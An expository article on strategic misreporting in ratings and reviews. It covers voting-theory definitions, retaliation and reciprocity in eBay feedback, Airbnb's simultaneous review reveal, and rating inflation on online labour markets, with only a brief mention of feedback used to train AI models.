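# Strategic misreporting in ratings, reviews and feedback systems, and what it predicts for feedback to AI

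## What counts as a strategic misreport

Websites and apps collect judgements from their users. Buyers rate sellers, diners review restaurants, listeners press "like" on songs, and visitors to ranking sites vote for the better of two answers from AI models. Companies turn these judgements into average scores, charts, recommendations and newly trained models that other people rely on. Some users care about the result and answer with it in mind. A guest gives five stars to a mediocre flat because the host is about to rate the guest. A listener skips a song she enjoys because she does not want thirty more like it.

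Election theorists have long studied strategic misreporting as strategic or tactical voting. Economists also find it in online marketplaces, and computer scientists find it in recommendation algorithms. It also matters for AI, because developers train models on people's comparisons of answers, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

### The basic terms

A report is whatever a person submits to a system: a score, a review, a vote, a like, a play or a comparison of two answers. A sincere report states the person's actual opinion on the question the system asks. A strategic misreport departs from that opinion because of the effect the person expects the report to have. Tapping the wrong star is not a strategic misreport, because it is an accident. Nor is an honest one-star review posted in the hope of hurting a bad restaurant, because it states the reviewer's actual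 opinion.

Sincerity is also different from accuracy. A sincere rater can be badly wrong about a restaurant, and a misreport can be closer to the truth than the rater's real opinion. The term "strategic misreport" also doesn't imply blame. *Barriers to Manipulation in Voting*, a handbook chapter on election rules, uses even "manipulation" as a technical term for reporting one's preferences incorrectly for strategic reasons.

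The definition requires a question that the report answers. A star rating comes with one, but a click or a play does not. Vlek's lecture slides on the theory of voting, *Allan Gibbard*, point out that a procedure for turning actions into outcomes does not by itself specify which action would be "honest". For clicks and plays, *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation* (Cen, Ilyas and colleagues, 2024) offers a usable baseline. Its "naive" user responds to each song or video in whatever way is most enjoyable at that moment. Its "strategic" user responds in the way that maximises expected enjoyment summed over all the recommendations still to come, and so may give up some pleasure now for a better feed later. On this baseline, listening to a song for exactly as long as one enjoys it is the sincere report.

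An aggregation rule is the procedure that turns many reports into one output. *Social choice theory* (List, 2013) describes the field as the study of how individual inputs, such as votes and judgements, become collective outputs. The rule may be as simple as an average, but it may also be hard to notice. When developers train a model on many people's comparisons, the formula that scores the model's errors during training determines how much each person's view counts, even if nobody thought of it as a voting rule.

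### A worked example

Five people rate a café, and the site displays the mean. Their opinions are 2, 3, 3, 4 and 5 stars. If everyone reports sincerely, the mean is 17 ÷ 5 = 3.4. The rater whose opinion is 4 stars wants the displayed mean to be closer to 4, so she reports 5, which raises it to 18 ÷ 5 = 3.6.

Now suppose the site displays the median, the middle report when all five are sorted. If everyone reports sincerely, the median is 3. If she changes her 4 to a 5, the reports are 2, 3, 3, 5 and 5, and the median is still 3, as it would be whatever she submitted.

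People with moderate opinions can have reason to exaggerate too. A rater whose honest score is 3 finds a mean of 3.4 too high and can lower it to exactly 3.0 by reporting 1. Readers would take that person for an angry customer. Misreports can also cancel out. If the rater whose honest score is 4 reports 5 and the rater whose honest score is 2 reports 1, the mean is still 3.4 although two of the five reports are false, so a plausible average is weak evidence that the raters were sincere.

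An and Du (2026), in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*, a survey of auctions and voting rules that neural networks learn from data, describe a measure of the temptation called regret. It is the most that one person could gain by misreporting while everyone else's reports stay fixed:

regret = max over r′ of u(r′, others) − u(r, others)

Here r is the person's sincere report, r′ is any report they could submit instead, and u is how much they like the outcome. Suppose a rater loses one unit of satisfaction for every star between the displayed score and their own opinion. Under the mean, the rater who thinks 4 can shrink that gap from 0.6 to 0.4, so her regret is 0.2, while under the median it is 0. A rule is strategyproof when nobody can get an outcome they prefer by misreporting, which means regret is zero for every person and every combination of opinions.

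### The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem

Few rules are strategyproof. Gibbard (1973), in *Manipulation of Voting Schemes*, and the economist Mark Satterthwaite independently proved the central result for rules that pick one outcome from voters' rankings without using chance. If such a rule can produce three or more outcomes, then either one voter dictates the result or some voter, in some situation, can get an outcome they prefer by misreporting.

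The median in the café example is consistent with the theorem, because the theorem allows voters to hold any preferences. The café's raters each have one favourite score and like other scores less the further they are from it. When preferences are restricted in this way, no rater can gain by misreporting under the median, though median rules have other drawbacks.

Gibbard derived the voting result from a broader one that also covers procedures where people do something other than rank candidates. Outside trivial cases, no procedure without an element of chance can guarantee that every participant has one action that is best whatever the others do. The same problem therefore arises when people give stars or likes.

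The theorem shows that a misreport can benefit the person who makes it. It does not show how often the opportunity arises, or whether people notice it or take it.

### When a misreport is worth making

Four conditions make misreporting worthwhile. They are a working checklist for comparing one system with another, and have no standing as a published result.

- The person has a stake in the outcome.
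- The person believes that their report can move it.
- The person knows which way to push.
- The misreport costs little.

A rater's stake in the outcome can be concern for someone else. In *Reputation Inflation*, a study of an online labour market, Filippas, Horton and Golden (2020) argue that employers give generous public ratings partly because a bad rating would harm the worker. The stake can also be self-interest, as in *Discovery of Bias and Strategic Behavior in Crowdsourced Performance Assessment* (2019), which covers employees who rate themselves and one another and whose standing depends on the result. Ranking each employee using only the ratings they gave would have improved their percentile rank by about 6.5% on average. Employees who sincerely overrate themselves would produce the same figure, so it is at best suggestive evidence of strategic misreporting.

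People should believe less in their own influence as the number of raters grows. Changing one report by one star moves the mean by 1/n, where n is the number of reports, so the mean moves 0.2 stars with five raters and 0.001 with a thousand. A lone reviewer can barely move a popular product's rating unless they recruit others or open more accounts. Users have more influence over a personal recommendation feed, because they supply most of the evidence about their own taste. A misreport can be strategic even if the person is wrong about their influence. In Cen and colleagues' model, users act on what they think the algorithm does, regardless of how it actually works.

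It can be hard to know which way to misreport. The café rater has to know that the mean is below 4, because if it were 4.6 she would want to push it down. Cen and colleagues describe two users who enjoy a cat video equally and both fear a feed full of cats. The user who thinks the algorithm tracks viewing time stops the video early, while the one who thinks it tracks only likes watches to the end but doesn't click "like".

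Misreporting can take effort, carry a risk of getting caught, or mean giving up something enjoyable. A listener who skips a good song misses the rest of it, while one who presses "dislike" and lets it play loses nothing. Conscience also discourages misreporting, but not equally in both directions. *Biases in online reputation systems* (Sterner, 2026), a survey of the empirical research, cites an experiment by Choi and colleagues in which participants thought negative fake reviews were more immoral than positive ones.

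### Selection, herding, error and protest

Many ratings are misleading even though nobody misreported. Sterner writes each rating as r̂ = r + ε, where r is the score an objective reviewer would give and ε is an error. Strategic reports push the average error away from zero, and so does selection, where the people who report differ from those who stay silent. Herding, where raters follow earlier ratings, makes the errors similar to one another, while random carelessness only spreads them out. An analyst therefore can't tell from a skewed average alone whether people misreported or some stayed silent.

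*Mechanisms for Making Crowds Truthful* (2014) distinguishes misreporting from selection. People with moderate views tend not to leave reviews, so the reviews that remain are sincere but unrepresentative. Other users lie to gain from the distorted reputation. A dissatisfied buyer who says nothing because the seller might retaliate is harder to classify, because the motive is strategic but there is no false report. Under the definitions above, this is selection with a strategic cause, and a count of false ratings would miss it.

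Herding is hard to classify because other people's ratings can change a person's mind. Suppose a diner thinks a meal was poor, then reads forty glowing reviews and decides the kitchen had an off night. If she gives the restaurant four stars, she is being sincere. Sterner describes a harder case, from a field experiment in which Muchnik and colleagues planted the first vote on items on a social news site. A planted positive vote raised the probability of further positive votes by 32%. A planted negative vote brought more negative votes, but also more positive ones that partly offset them. The vote counts don't show why people cast those positive votes. Some may have liked the item. Others may have wanted to correct a score they thought unfair, and if they didn't like the item themselves, their votes were strategic misreports.

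Careless error covers ratings that answer the wrong question or are influenced by something irrelevant. Brandes and Dover, in a study Sterner cites, found that people rate a past hotel stay lower if it is raining at home when they write the review. They don't expect to gain anything by doing so. A one-star product review for a late parcel is harder to classify. Buyers often confuse the product with its delivery, in which case the low score is a mistake. But a buyer who knows the difference and marks down the product anyway, because the seller will notice that score, has made a strategic misreport.

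The most disputed cases are protest ratings. *Ideology-driven polarisation in online ratings* (2021) examines the review bombing of the video game *The Last of Us Part II*. Review bombing is a burst of extreme scores meant to move the displayed score or to make a point. Two players may give the game zero in identical reviews when only one of them is misreporting. The zero is sincere if the player found the story so objectionable that they thought the game deserved nothing, but not if they thought it was worth five out of ten and gave zero to lower the displayed score.

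### How researchers detect a misreport they cannot see

Researchers can't observe the opinion behind a rating, so they look for a change that shouldn't affect a sincere rater and check whether the reports shift anyway. The result nearly always applies to a group of raters and seldom identifies a particular false report.

Platforms sometimes make the change themselves by altering their rules. Airbnb used to publish each review at once, so whoever wrote second could reward or punish the first review. Fradkin and colleagues ran a field experiment that revealed both reviews at the same time. Sterner reports that the correlation between guests' and hosts' ratings fell by 48% and that reviews became slightly more negative. This is what one would expect if people had been rating with the reply in mind. The effect on scores was small, though. Filippas and colleagues put the drop in the share of five-star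 ratings at 1.2%. The new rule also raised the rate at which hosts left reviews by 9.8%, so part of the shift may be due to selection.

A rule change can also alter what people are rating. In 2008 eBay stopped sellers from leaving negative feedback about buyers. Hui and colleagues found that negative reviews then fell by 50%, and attributed the fall to sellers working harder for good ratings once they could no longer threaten to retaliate. Complaints should have risen if fear of retaliation had been holding buyers back, so anyone who looked only at the number of complaints would have concluded, probably wrongly, that buyers had been candid all along.

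Comparing private with public ratings avoids that trouble, because both concern the same transaction. The labour market that Filippas and colleagues studied began asking employers for a private rating that neither the worker nor future employers would see. Among employers who said privately that they would definitely not hire the worker again, 28.4% gave that worker four or more stars in public. Employers essentially never gave a good private rating and a bad public one. This one-sidedness is persuasive because carelessness would have produced mismatches in both directions. After ten months the platform began showing the private scores to future employers as batched averages. Those scores began rising immediately, while the tone of employers' written comments changed little.

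Randomised instructions give the researcher the most control. Cen and colleagues built a music player and recruited 750 people to listen for two five-minute sessions; 657 remained in the final sample. The researchers told half of the participants that their behaviour would shape personal recommendations at the end, and told the other half that the study concerned the general population's taste. Before the second session, they told some participants that the algorithm would pay more attention to likes and dislikes, told others that it would pay more attention to listening time, and told the rest neither. In fact, the player chose songs at random throughout. Random assignment should even out differences in musical taste between the groups, so the researchers don't need to know what any participant really liked.

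Participants who were told that likes mattered used the like and dislike buttons 1.9 times as much as those who were told that listening time mattered. This is good evidence that people adapt to what they believe about an algorithm. It is weaker evidence of misreporting in the strict sense, because someone who presses "like" more often, but only on songs they like, is still giving accurate feedback. In the survey afterwards, some participants described clearer misreporting, saying that they ignore content they enjoy to avoid getting too much of it.

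Timing is the easiest clue to obtain, since platforms already record it. Under eBay's old rules, buyers with praise to give had reason to post early and invite praise in return, while buyers with a complaint had reason to wait. Klein and colleagues found that pattern: positive feedback came earlier, and negative feedback grew more likely towards the end of the period allowed. The delay can also be innocent, as an unhappy buyer may first spend two weeks trying to get a refund. Dellarocas and Wood combined the timing of feedback with the cases in which only one side left any to estimate how satisfied traders actually were. More than 99% of eBay feedback was positive, but Sterner reports that Dellarocas and Wood estimated buyers had been satisfied in 78.9% of transactions. That estimate depends on interpreting missing feedback correctly.

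## Retaliation and reciprocity between buyers and sellers

In a two-sided rating system, the two parties to a trade rate each other. In the mid-2000s, the auction site eBay let buyers and sellers rate each other positive, neutral or negative, and it published each rating immediately. Whoever waited could therefore read the other's rating before responding. Some traders reciprocated good ratings, and some retaliated against bad ones by giving a bad rating in return.

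### How an honest complaint becomes costly

Suppose a buyer pays promptly for a vase and it arrives chipped. A negative rating would warn later buyers but do little for her, because her purchase is over. The seller sees the rating at once and can retaliate with a negative rating of her, even though she did nothing wrong. Bolton, Greiner and Ockenfels (2012), in *Engineering Trust*, found that about 65% of the eBay traders in one of their samples had both bought and sold. eBay's feedback score combined ratings from both roles, so a negative rating she received as a buyer would also count against her when she sold something.

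Let b be the value a dissatisfied buyer places on warning others, p the probability that the seller retaliates, and c the harm a negative rating from him would do her. Complaining is worthwhile only if b > p × c. If c is 10 and p is 0.4, she complains only when the warning is worth more than 4 to her. Staying silent does her no harm, and giving a positive rating may earn her one in return, but only the positive rating is a strategic misreport. She can also lower p by waiting to complain honestly until the seller has little time to reply.

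A seller may retaliate out of anger, or to show future buyers who look through his record that complaints have consequences. If this deters enough buyers from complaining, he seldom needs to retaliate, so a small number of retaliatory ratings is compatible with a large number of missing complaints.

Reciprocity also does some good. Most people have no selfish reason to record that a trade went well unless they hope for a positive rating in return. Sellers commonly wrote to buyers offering this exchange, and eBay sold a tool for $15.99 a month that could reciprocate positive ratings automatically. Redesigning the system to prevent retaliation therefore risked losing honest praise too.

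### Matching ratings and last-minute complaints on eBay

Bolton and colleagues examined about 700,000 completed eBay transactions from seven countries in 2006 and 2007. Buyers and sellers each left a rating about 70% of the time. If they had decided independently, both would have rated in about 49% of transactions (0.7 × 0.7), but both did so in 64%. Sellers were particularly responsive, leaving a rating in 87.4% of cases when the buyer had already done so and in 51.4% when the buyer had not.

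The content of the ratings also matched. Bolton and colleagues found a Kendall's tau of 0.71 across all the pairs. This correlation is 1 when two sets of ratings rank the trades identically and near 0 when they are unrelated. Openly retaliatory ratings appeared in less than 1.2% of the transactions in which both sides left a rating.

The timing of ratings is better evidence of the complaints that people held back. In *Last Minute Feedback* (2006), Klein, Lambertz and colleagues collected data on 2,471,459 eBay auctions in which at least one party had left a rating. The first rating was positive in 98.2% of them. About 71% of those positive ratings received a positive reply, while about 37% of negative first ratings received a negative one. Most of the other negative first ratings received no reply.

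That 37% probably understates the danger of complaining early, because people with complaints tended to wait, and the later someone left the first rating, the less likely the other party was to respond. eBay guaranteed to accept ratings for 90 days after an auction. The share of ratings that were negative or neutral rose during the first 30 to 40 days, stayed roughly level for weeks, and then jumped on the ninetieth day. In Klein and colleagues' regression, the jump in the final half-day was about 6 percentage points.

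Late delivery can explain why complaints arrive later than praise, but it can't easily explain a jump on day 90, the last day for leaving a rating. The pattern was also stronger among experienced traders, who had had more chances to learn how the system worked. A company called Auctionhawk advertised a paid service that would post a customer's rating at the last minute. Users complained online that eBay sometimes accepted ratings after the ninetieth day, so they couldn't be sure exactly when the deadline was.

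### Did both parties just have the same bad trade?

Matching negative ratings don't prove retaliation. If a parcel arrives late and an angry exchange of emails follows, both parties may sincerely think the trade went badly. Matching positive ratings may likewise be sincere when a trade goes well.

The order of the ratings helps to separate reciprocity from shared experience. If shared experience were the only cause, the two ratings should match about equally closely whoever rated first. In the data of Bolton and colleagues, the correlation was 0.88 when the seller rated second and 0.35 when the buyer did. Sellers who gave a negative rating took a median of 0.77 days to do so after receiving a negative, and 2.98 days after receiving a positive. In more than 70% of the cases where only the buyer complained, the buyer had waited for the seller's rating first.

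The evidence is more mixed from sites that hide each rating until both parties have rated or time runs out. RentACoder, a site where programmers bid for contracts, adopted this "double-blind" rule in 2005. Across 192,392 transactions, the average monthly correlation between the two sides' ratings fell from 0.62 before the change to 0.21 after it, so most of the agreement had apparently depended on seeing the other rating. But on MercadoLivre, eBay's Brazilian site, the correlation was 0.79 under a blind rule, slightly higher than on eBay's American site, so shared experience can evidently produce close agreement by itself. Brazilian buyers also gave neutral, negative or later withdrawn ratings 18.7% of the time, compared with 1.4% in the United States, though differences in postal service, payment and local habits could account for much of that gap.

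Bolton and colleagues used a laboratory market to rule out a bad trade as the shared cause of negative ratings from both sides. They had 192 students in Cologne trade for 60 rounds. In each round, one seller offered a good to three bidders. The winner's payment went through automatically, and the seller then chose the quality of the good, from 0 to 100%. Higher quality cost the seller more and was worth more to the buyer. The buyer had no way to cheat, so any negative rating from a seller was strategic or spiteful.

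The eBay pattern still appeared. The correlation between buyers' and sellers' ratings was 0.90 when the seller could see the buyer's rating and respond to it, and 0.36 when both rated in the same step. The remaining correlation is surprising because these sellers had nothing to complain about and hadn't seen the buyer's rating. Perhaps sellers who had shipped poor goods expected a bad rating and retaliated in advance. If so, hiding the ratings would not stop all retaliation, because sellers could still act on the rating they expected.

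### Blind and one-sided ratings in the laboratory

The experiment also compared the ordinary rating system with two fixes that eBay was considering. In the ordinary version, a participant who had not yet rated could see the other's rating and respond to it. In the blind version, both had to rate at the same time. The third version kept the open ratings but let the buyer also score quality from 1 to 5. The seller could not see this score before replying, and future buyers saw only the average of these scores. In every version, participants paid a small fee to leave an ordinary rating, which represented the effort of writing one.

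| | Open ratings | Blind ratings | Open ratings plus one-sided score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buyers who left a rating | about 80% | 68% | 77% |
| Sellers who left a rating | about 60% | 34% | 57% |
| Correlation between the two ratings | 0.68 | 0.41 | 0.76 |
| Chance of high quality from a seller with a feedback score of 10 | about 50% | about 80% | about 80% |
| Lowest feedback score at which trusting the seller pays | 6 | 1 | 1 |
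| Value created by trade, compared with open ratings | – | 16% higher, not statistically significant | 27% higher |

The feedback score in the table is the number of positive ratings minus the number of negative ones, and high quality means 90% or more. Under every version, buyers rated perfect goods positively and terrible ones negatively. Buyers rated mediocre goods, those with quality between 40% and 99%, more harshly under both repaired versions, so a good record became better evidence that the next purchase would go well.

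Better information should encourage buyers to bid more and sellers to deliver higher quality. With open ratings alone, traders achieved 47% of the value that perfect trading would have produced. Average prices and quality rose under both repairs, but the increases were statistically significant only with the one-sided score. The blind version's gains were smaller and could have been chance, since each version had only eight independent groups of traders. Blind rating also discouraged people from leaving ratings, as designers had feared.

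The one-sided score worked even though reciprocity continued in the ordinary ratings, which remained highly correlated. Buyers could now be candid in the one-sided score without risking retaliation. Part of the improvement came from the finer five-point scale, so Bolton and colleagues converted the scores to three points and repeated the analysis. The converted scores still helped to predict quality, which is good evidence that safety from retaliation also contributed.

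### eBay's changes in 2007 and 2008

eBay introduced one-sided scores in spring 2007. Buyers could now rate the description, communication, shipping time and shipping charges from 1 to 5, alongside the ordinary rating. Sellers saw only averages, and only after ten buyers had rated them.

Comparing buyers' public ratings with their detailed scores directly exposed some misreports. About 15% of buyers whose detailed scores averaged 1, the worst possible, publicly gave the seller a positive, as did about 30% of those whose scores averaged 2. They had reason to be cautious, because sellers retaliated in 46.8% of cases when a buyer with the lowest detailed scores also left a public negative, but in only 0.4% when the buyer left a public positive. Slightly under 2% of detailed scores averaged 1 or 2, so the contradictory pairs made up less than 1% of the total. That count excludes buyers who left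 no feedback.

In 2008 eBay went further and banned sellers from giving buyers negative ratings. Complaints then fell by 50%, which Hui and colleagues credited to better conduct by sellers. The fall is a poor test of whether buyers became more candid, because they had already had a safe way to complain for a year. eBay also abolished the mutual withdrawal of ratings in 2008, which should have left more complaints on the record. The fall despite that change strengthens the case that sellers improved, but it doesn't show how many complaints buyers had been withholding out of fear. The ban may also have made it easier for dishonest buyers to extract refunds by threatening bad ratings, since sellers can no longer answer in kind. The evidence for that kind of blackmail is mostly anecdotal.

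### Airbnb's simultaneous reveal

Airbnb ran a cleaner test, a field experiment, in May and June 2014. Fradkin, Grewal and Holtz (2021), in *Reciprocity and Unveiling in Two-sided Reputation Systems*, compared a randomly assigned control group, whose reviews were published immediately under the old rule, with a treatment group whose reviews stayed hidden until both parties had written one.

The new rule lowered the share of guests' reviews with five stars from 74% to 73%. The share with text that a classifier labeled negative rose from 13% to 14%. For hosts' reviews of guests, the share with negative text rose by about 0.2 percentage points from a base of 3%. These changes are all small and in the direction we would expect if there were less fear and less flattery.

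They can be consistent with the 48% fall in the correlation between guests' and hosts' ratings reported in the previous section, because when nearly everyone gives good ratings, the correlation depends on a handful of bad ones. In an invented example of 1,000 trades, 20 buyers complain, 10 of their sellers retaliate, and everyone else gives a positive rating. The correlation is 0.70. If only 2 sellers retaliate, it drops to 0.31, although buyers' ratings are unchanged. RentACoder's figures also showed a large fall in the correlation and no significant change in average ratings. A fall in the correlation is therefore good evidence that retaliation or reciprocity has declined, but poor evidence that the displayed averages were badly wrong.

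Fradkin and colleagues found little evidence that the effect was modest because users needed time to understand the new rule. When Airbnb extended the rule to everyone, the control group's review rate quickly rose to match the treatment group's, which didn't jump again. Ratings after the wider launch also shifted as they had in the experiment, with fewer five-star reviews and more three- and four-star ones.

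Fear of retaliation was probably only a small part of why ratings stayed high. Many guests had presumably enjoyed their stay. Others may have rounded up their ratings out of kindness to the host, a motive that blind reviewing doesn't remove.

The rule also led more people to write reviews, the opposite of what happened in the Cologne laboratory. Fradkin and colleagues attribute the increase to users' curiosity about the other party's review, their wish to make their own review visible, or both. Under the new rule, guests were 39% more likely to review within a day of the host's review, and hosts were 74% more likely to review within a day of the guest's. Airbnb users had to write a review to see the other party's early, whereas laboratory participants gained no such access by paying to rate. Designers who worry that blind ratings will reduce participation can apparently encourage people to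 review by letting them see the other party's review sooner if they do.

Better-protected reviews did not measurably reduce adverse selection in the experiment, meaning that guests did not shift noticeably from poor listings to good ones. A one-point change in the share of five-star reviews may be too small for travellers to notice. Airbnb nevertheless adopted the blind rule across the site in July 2014 and cut the time allowed for reviewing to 14 days, according to The Next Web's *Airbnb revamps its review system* (2014). Under this rule, a host who expects a bad review can keep it hidden until the deadline by not reviewing the guest, so a shorter deadline limits the delay.

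### Withdrawal as a bargaining tool

From 2004 to 2008, eBay let a buyer and seller cancel their ratings of each other if both agreed. The rule was meant to reward sellers for fixing problems. For example, a seller who replaced a chipped vase could ask the buyer to remove the complaint.

But a seller could also get rid of the complaint without replacing anything. He could leave the buyer negative feedback, wait for her to worry about her own record, and offer to withdraw both ratings. If she agreed, she got her clean profile back, but future buyers lost the warning. One adviser writing for online sellers in 2007 recommended leaving negative feedback before opening negotiations because "it gives you leverage".

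Bolton, Greiner and Ockenfels (2015), in *Conflict Resolution vs. Conflict Escalation in Online Markets*, examined feedback withdrawal in 573,567 eBay transactions from June 2007. Within about four months, 16.3% of buyers' negative ratings had been removed, and requests to withdraw another 9.5% were still open. Only about 45% of all removals came through mutual withdrawal, since eBay also deleted ratings for other reasons, such as an unpaid item. Sellers who had answered a negative rating with one of their own asked for withdrawal in 39% of cases, compared with 16.2% for sellers who had left no rating.

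The tactic worked less well than the advice suggested. Requests succeeded less often when the seller had retaliated against a negative. Perhaps quarrelsome sellers are bad at negotiating, or perhaps buyers who had already been cheated refused to give in, even though refusing left a negative on their own profiles. eBay's records were not enough to distinguish these explanations, because they didn't show who had behaved badly in the trade or what the parties said afterwards.

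Bolton and colleagues therefore built another laboratory market, with 248 participants and 60 rounds. This time both sides could cheat, the buyer by keeping the money and the seller by shipping poor goods. After they rated each other, the buyer could still pay and the seller could still improve the quality. In half of the sessions, participants could then withdraw negative ratings.

When both sides rated each other, the option to withdraw ratings made participants behave worse even before anyone used it. Buyers initially paid in 57% of trades with the option and 80% without it, and average quality was 33% instead of 43%. Participants also gave worse ratings to partners who had behaved well, presumably to have something to bargain with later. Buyers who had paid received a positive rating 76% of the time with the option and 93% without it. For sellers who had delivered more than 50% quality,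 the figures were 72% and 97%. The ratings left after withdrawals were also less informative about how people had behaved.

The harm to trading partly faded once participants could make amends, and the difference in quality was no longer statistically significant. Participants agreed to trade about equally often with the option (81%) and without it (80%). The harm to the ratings themselves was clearer.

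Letting traders withdraw ratings by mutual agreement could make the problem worse if ratings are also blind. Klein and colleagues point out that traders who can't see each other's ratings would have reason to leave a negative one every time, so that after the reveal they could offer to withdraw it if the other trader did the same. A site that adopts blind ratings to encourage honesty would then have to stop traders from withdrawing ratings by agreement.

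Revision caused much less trouble when only buyers gave ratings. In the one-sided version of the experiment, quality was 42% with the option to revise and 47% without it, a difference that could have been due to chance. A seller who can't rate the buyer has no negative rating to withdraw in exchange, so has to improve the goods or persuade the buyer. After abolishing mutual withdrawal, eBay eventually allowed revision again on roughly these terms. Sellers could ask a buyer to change a rating, but could make at most five requests for every 1,000 ratings they received.

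## Why average ratings rise over time

Hiding ratings until both parties have submitted theirs protects raters from retaliation, but averages have kept rising on sites that do this. In the online labour market that Filippas, Horton and Golden studied, the average rating employers gave workers rose from 3.74 stars out of 5 at the start of 2007 to 4.85 in May 2016. The share of jobs that earned a perfect score rose from 33% to 85%.

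Average ratings may have risen because the workers improved, or because employers started giving more stars for the same work. Rating inflation is a rise caused by lower standards among raters rather than higher satisfaction. Filippas and colleagues compare it to the suspicion that colleges now give better grades for work that is no better than before.

### How the average becomes the standard

A bad rating can make it harder for a freelancer to get future jobs, and the employer who gave it can suffer as a result. She may feel guilty, or the freelancer may complain, criticise her elsewhere or refuse to work for her again. Filippas and colleagues cite a survey of the platform's employers in which 20% had felt pressure to leave more positive public feedback.

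These reasons for leniency explain why ratings are high, but not why they keep rising. If a two-star rating always did the same harm, employers would be about equally lenient every year. Filippas and colleagues argue that the harm grows as the average rises, because future employers judge each rating against the others they see. A three-star rating looks ordinary when the average is 3.5 but alarming when it is 4.8.

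A simplified version of their model shows how this becomes a loop. Let s be the employer's honest score and A the current average. Let k be the cost she bears for each star by which her rating falls below A, and t the value she places on being honest. If she must choose between reporting s and giving five stars, she gives five stars when

k × (A − s) > t, or equivalently s < A − t/k.

When the average rises, this cutoff rises too. Some employers who used to rate honestly then switch to giving five stars, which raises the average again.

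Suppose four equally common kinds of job deserve 2, 3, 4 and 5 stars, the quality of the work never changes, and t/k is 0.7. Employers will then give an honest score unless it is more than 0.7 stars below the average.

| Round | Average that employers have seen | Ratings they give | New average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none yet | 2, 3, 4, 5 | 3.50 |
| 2 | 3.50 | 5, 3, 4, 5 | 4.25 |
| 3 | 4.25 | 5, 5, 4, 5 | 4.75 |
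| 4 | 4.75 | 5, 5, 5, 5 | 5.00 |

Ratings reach the ceiling only because the standard employers compare them with rises. If everyone kept comparing ratings with the original 3.5, employers would inflate only the two-star job, and the average would stop at 4.25. Honesty can also limit inflation. When t/k is 1, the average settles at 4.75, and when it is 1.5, nobody misreports. Uncertainty about who was to blame should increase inflation, because an employer who suspects her own instructions were unclear will probably care less about recording the failure.

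The full model has a single stable outcome, in which inflation is universal even though raters get some benefit from telling the truth. In their 2019 working paper, Filippas and colleagues wrote that raters in this outcome give only good feedback, whatever the performance. By December 2020, they had softened this to say that raters are more likely to give good feedback. The later claim fits their data better, since about 15% of jobs still received less than a perfect score at the end of the period.

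### The rise in five marketplaces

Average ratings rose in all five marketplaces for which Filippas and colleagues obtained data over time. These were the main labour market, a competitor to it, a home-sharing site in four American and European cities, a site for renting out a durable asset, and a marketplace for services in six American cities. Some let customers choose the provider, while the services marketplace assigned one. All five had rules to prevent people from basing a rating on the one they had received, so fear of a bad rating in return is unlikely to be the main cause.

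For four of these marketplaces, though, the only evidence of lower standards is a rising average. Better search tools, lower prices or the departure of bad sellers could have produced the same trend. The researchers had enough detail to separate these improvements from lower standards only in the main labour market.

### Separating satisfaction from lower standards

Employers in that market write a comment as well as giving stars. Filippas and colleagues used the comments as a second measure of satisfaction, in three steps:

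1. They took comments and stars from a short period early in the data and fitted a model that predicts the stars from the text.
2. They applied the same model to later comments, which estimates how many stars employers would have given for those comments under the early standards.
3. They subtracted the predicted stars from the actual stars and attributed the remaining gap to inflation.

In an invented example, the average rating rises from 3.8 to 4.8 stars, while the average predicted from the comments rises from 3.8 to 4.2. Higher satisfaction then accounts for 0.4 stars of the increase, and inflation accounts for the other 0.6, or 60%.

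In their 2022 article, Filippas and colleagues attribute "much of the observed increase" to inflation. In the 2017 working paper, *Reputation in the Long-Run*, Filippas, Horton and Golden estimated that at least 35–45% of the increase over six years came from lower standards. The 2019 and 2020 versions put the share above 50%. Higher satisfaction can explain the rest, so it would be wrong to treat the whole rise as misreporting. A fair estimate is that inflation accounts for roughly half of the rise, though the true share could be higher or lower.

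The inflation estimate would be too low if comments had also become more flattering, because the method would count the extra flattery as satisfaction. It would be too high if employers had become happier in ways their comments didn't show. For example, an employer might write "good job, thanks" after either a decent project or a superb one. If projects improved but comments like this stayed the same, the method would count the resulting rise in ratings as inflation.

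A simpler check compares the star ratings given with the same words in different years. Employers who called the work "terrible" gave it an average of 1.4 stars in 2008 and 2.4 in 2015, according to Filippas and colleagues. It's hard to see how better workers could explain that. The researchers found the same pattern across other common sentences, so looser use of "terrible" is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

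Janssen and Ribar (2025) applied the same method in a less personal setting in *Expertise, accuracy, and reputation inflation in the wine market*, using about 5.45 million English-language reviews from the wine site Vivino. They also found inflation: the average rating rose from 3.67 in 2014 to 3.86 in 2020, while the average rating predicted from the text stayed at about 3.77. Their sample includes at most the 100 most recent reviews of each wine, so the older reviews come disproportionately from wines that few people review. But if the newer reviews simply covered better wines, the text should have become more positive too.

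Wine ratings rose far less than ratings of freelancers, as Filippas and colleagues' model would predict, because the thing being rated can't complain and the drinker seldom knows who made it. But experienced reviewers' average rose by 0.20 stars and everyone else's by 0.15, although Janssen and Ribar had expected experienced reviewers to resist inflation because their followers would notice a change in standards. Concern for the person being rated therefore can't easily explain all inflation. Some reviewers may sincerely change how they use the scale as they adjust to the scores they see around them.

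### Private ratings that became public

The labour market's private ratings show more directly what employers were holding back in public. From April 2013, employers gave these ratings by answering whether they would hire the same freelancer again for a similar project. Filippas and colleagues found that about 15% answered "probably not" or "definitely not", while fewer than 4% gave three stars or less in public over the same period.

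The trends over time are better evidence than those percentages, which don't measure quite the same thing. An employer can think the work deserved four stars and still prefer to hire someone else. From June 2014 the private question used a scale from 0 to 10, and over the following months the average private score fell while the average public score rose slightly. The same employers gave both scores for the same contracts, so if the work had been improving, the private scores should have risen too. Filippas and colleagues also tested whether employers had become stricter in private, and rejected that explanation.

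The rise in private scores after the platform released them to future employers helps to show whether employers inflate ratings out of kindness or fear. Because the platform released the scores only as averages over a batch, a freelancer usually couldn't tell who had given a low one. Filippas and colleagues reason that employers who feared only the freelancer's anger would therefore have had no reason to change their scores, while those who didn't want to damage the freelancer's prospects would have had good reason to, because the scores now affected who got hired.

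That is good evidence that employers acted out of kindness, but it doesn't rule out fear. Freelancers now had a reason to ask for high private scores, and some employers may not have trusted the batching to protect them. The change also wasn't a randomised experiment. But the tone of written comments changed little, so a sudden improvement in the work is unlikely to explain the higher scores.

### Which remedies last

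Private ratings stayed candid only while they had no consequences for the worker. After they were released, the average rose, and Filippas and colleagues projected in 2019 that at that pace it would reach the top of the private scale in about seven years. If a platform kept the scores secret and used them only to decide which workers to recommend, the same pressure could return once employers found out, because they would again know that a low score means less work for someone. Batching the scores has the same weakness, since it hides who gave a bad rating but doesn't make the rating less harmful to the worker.

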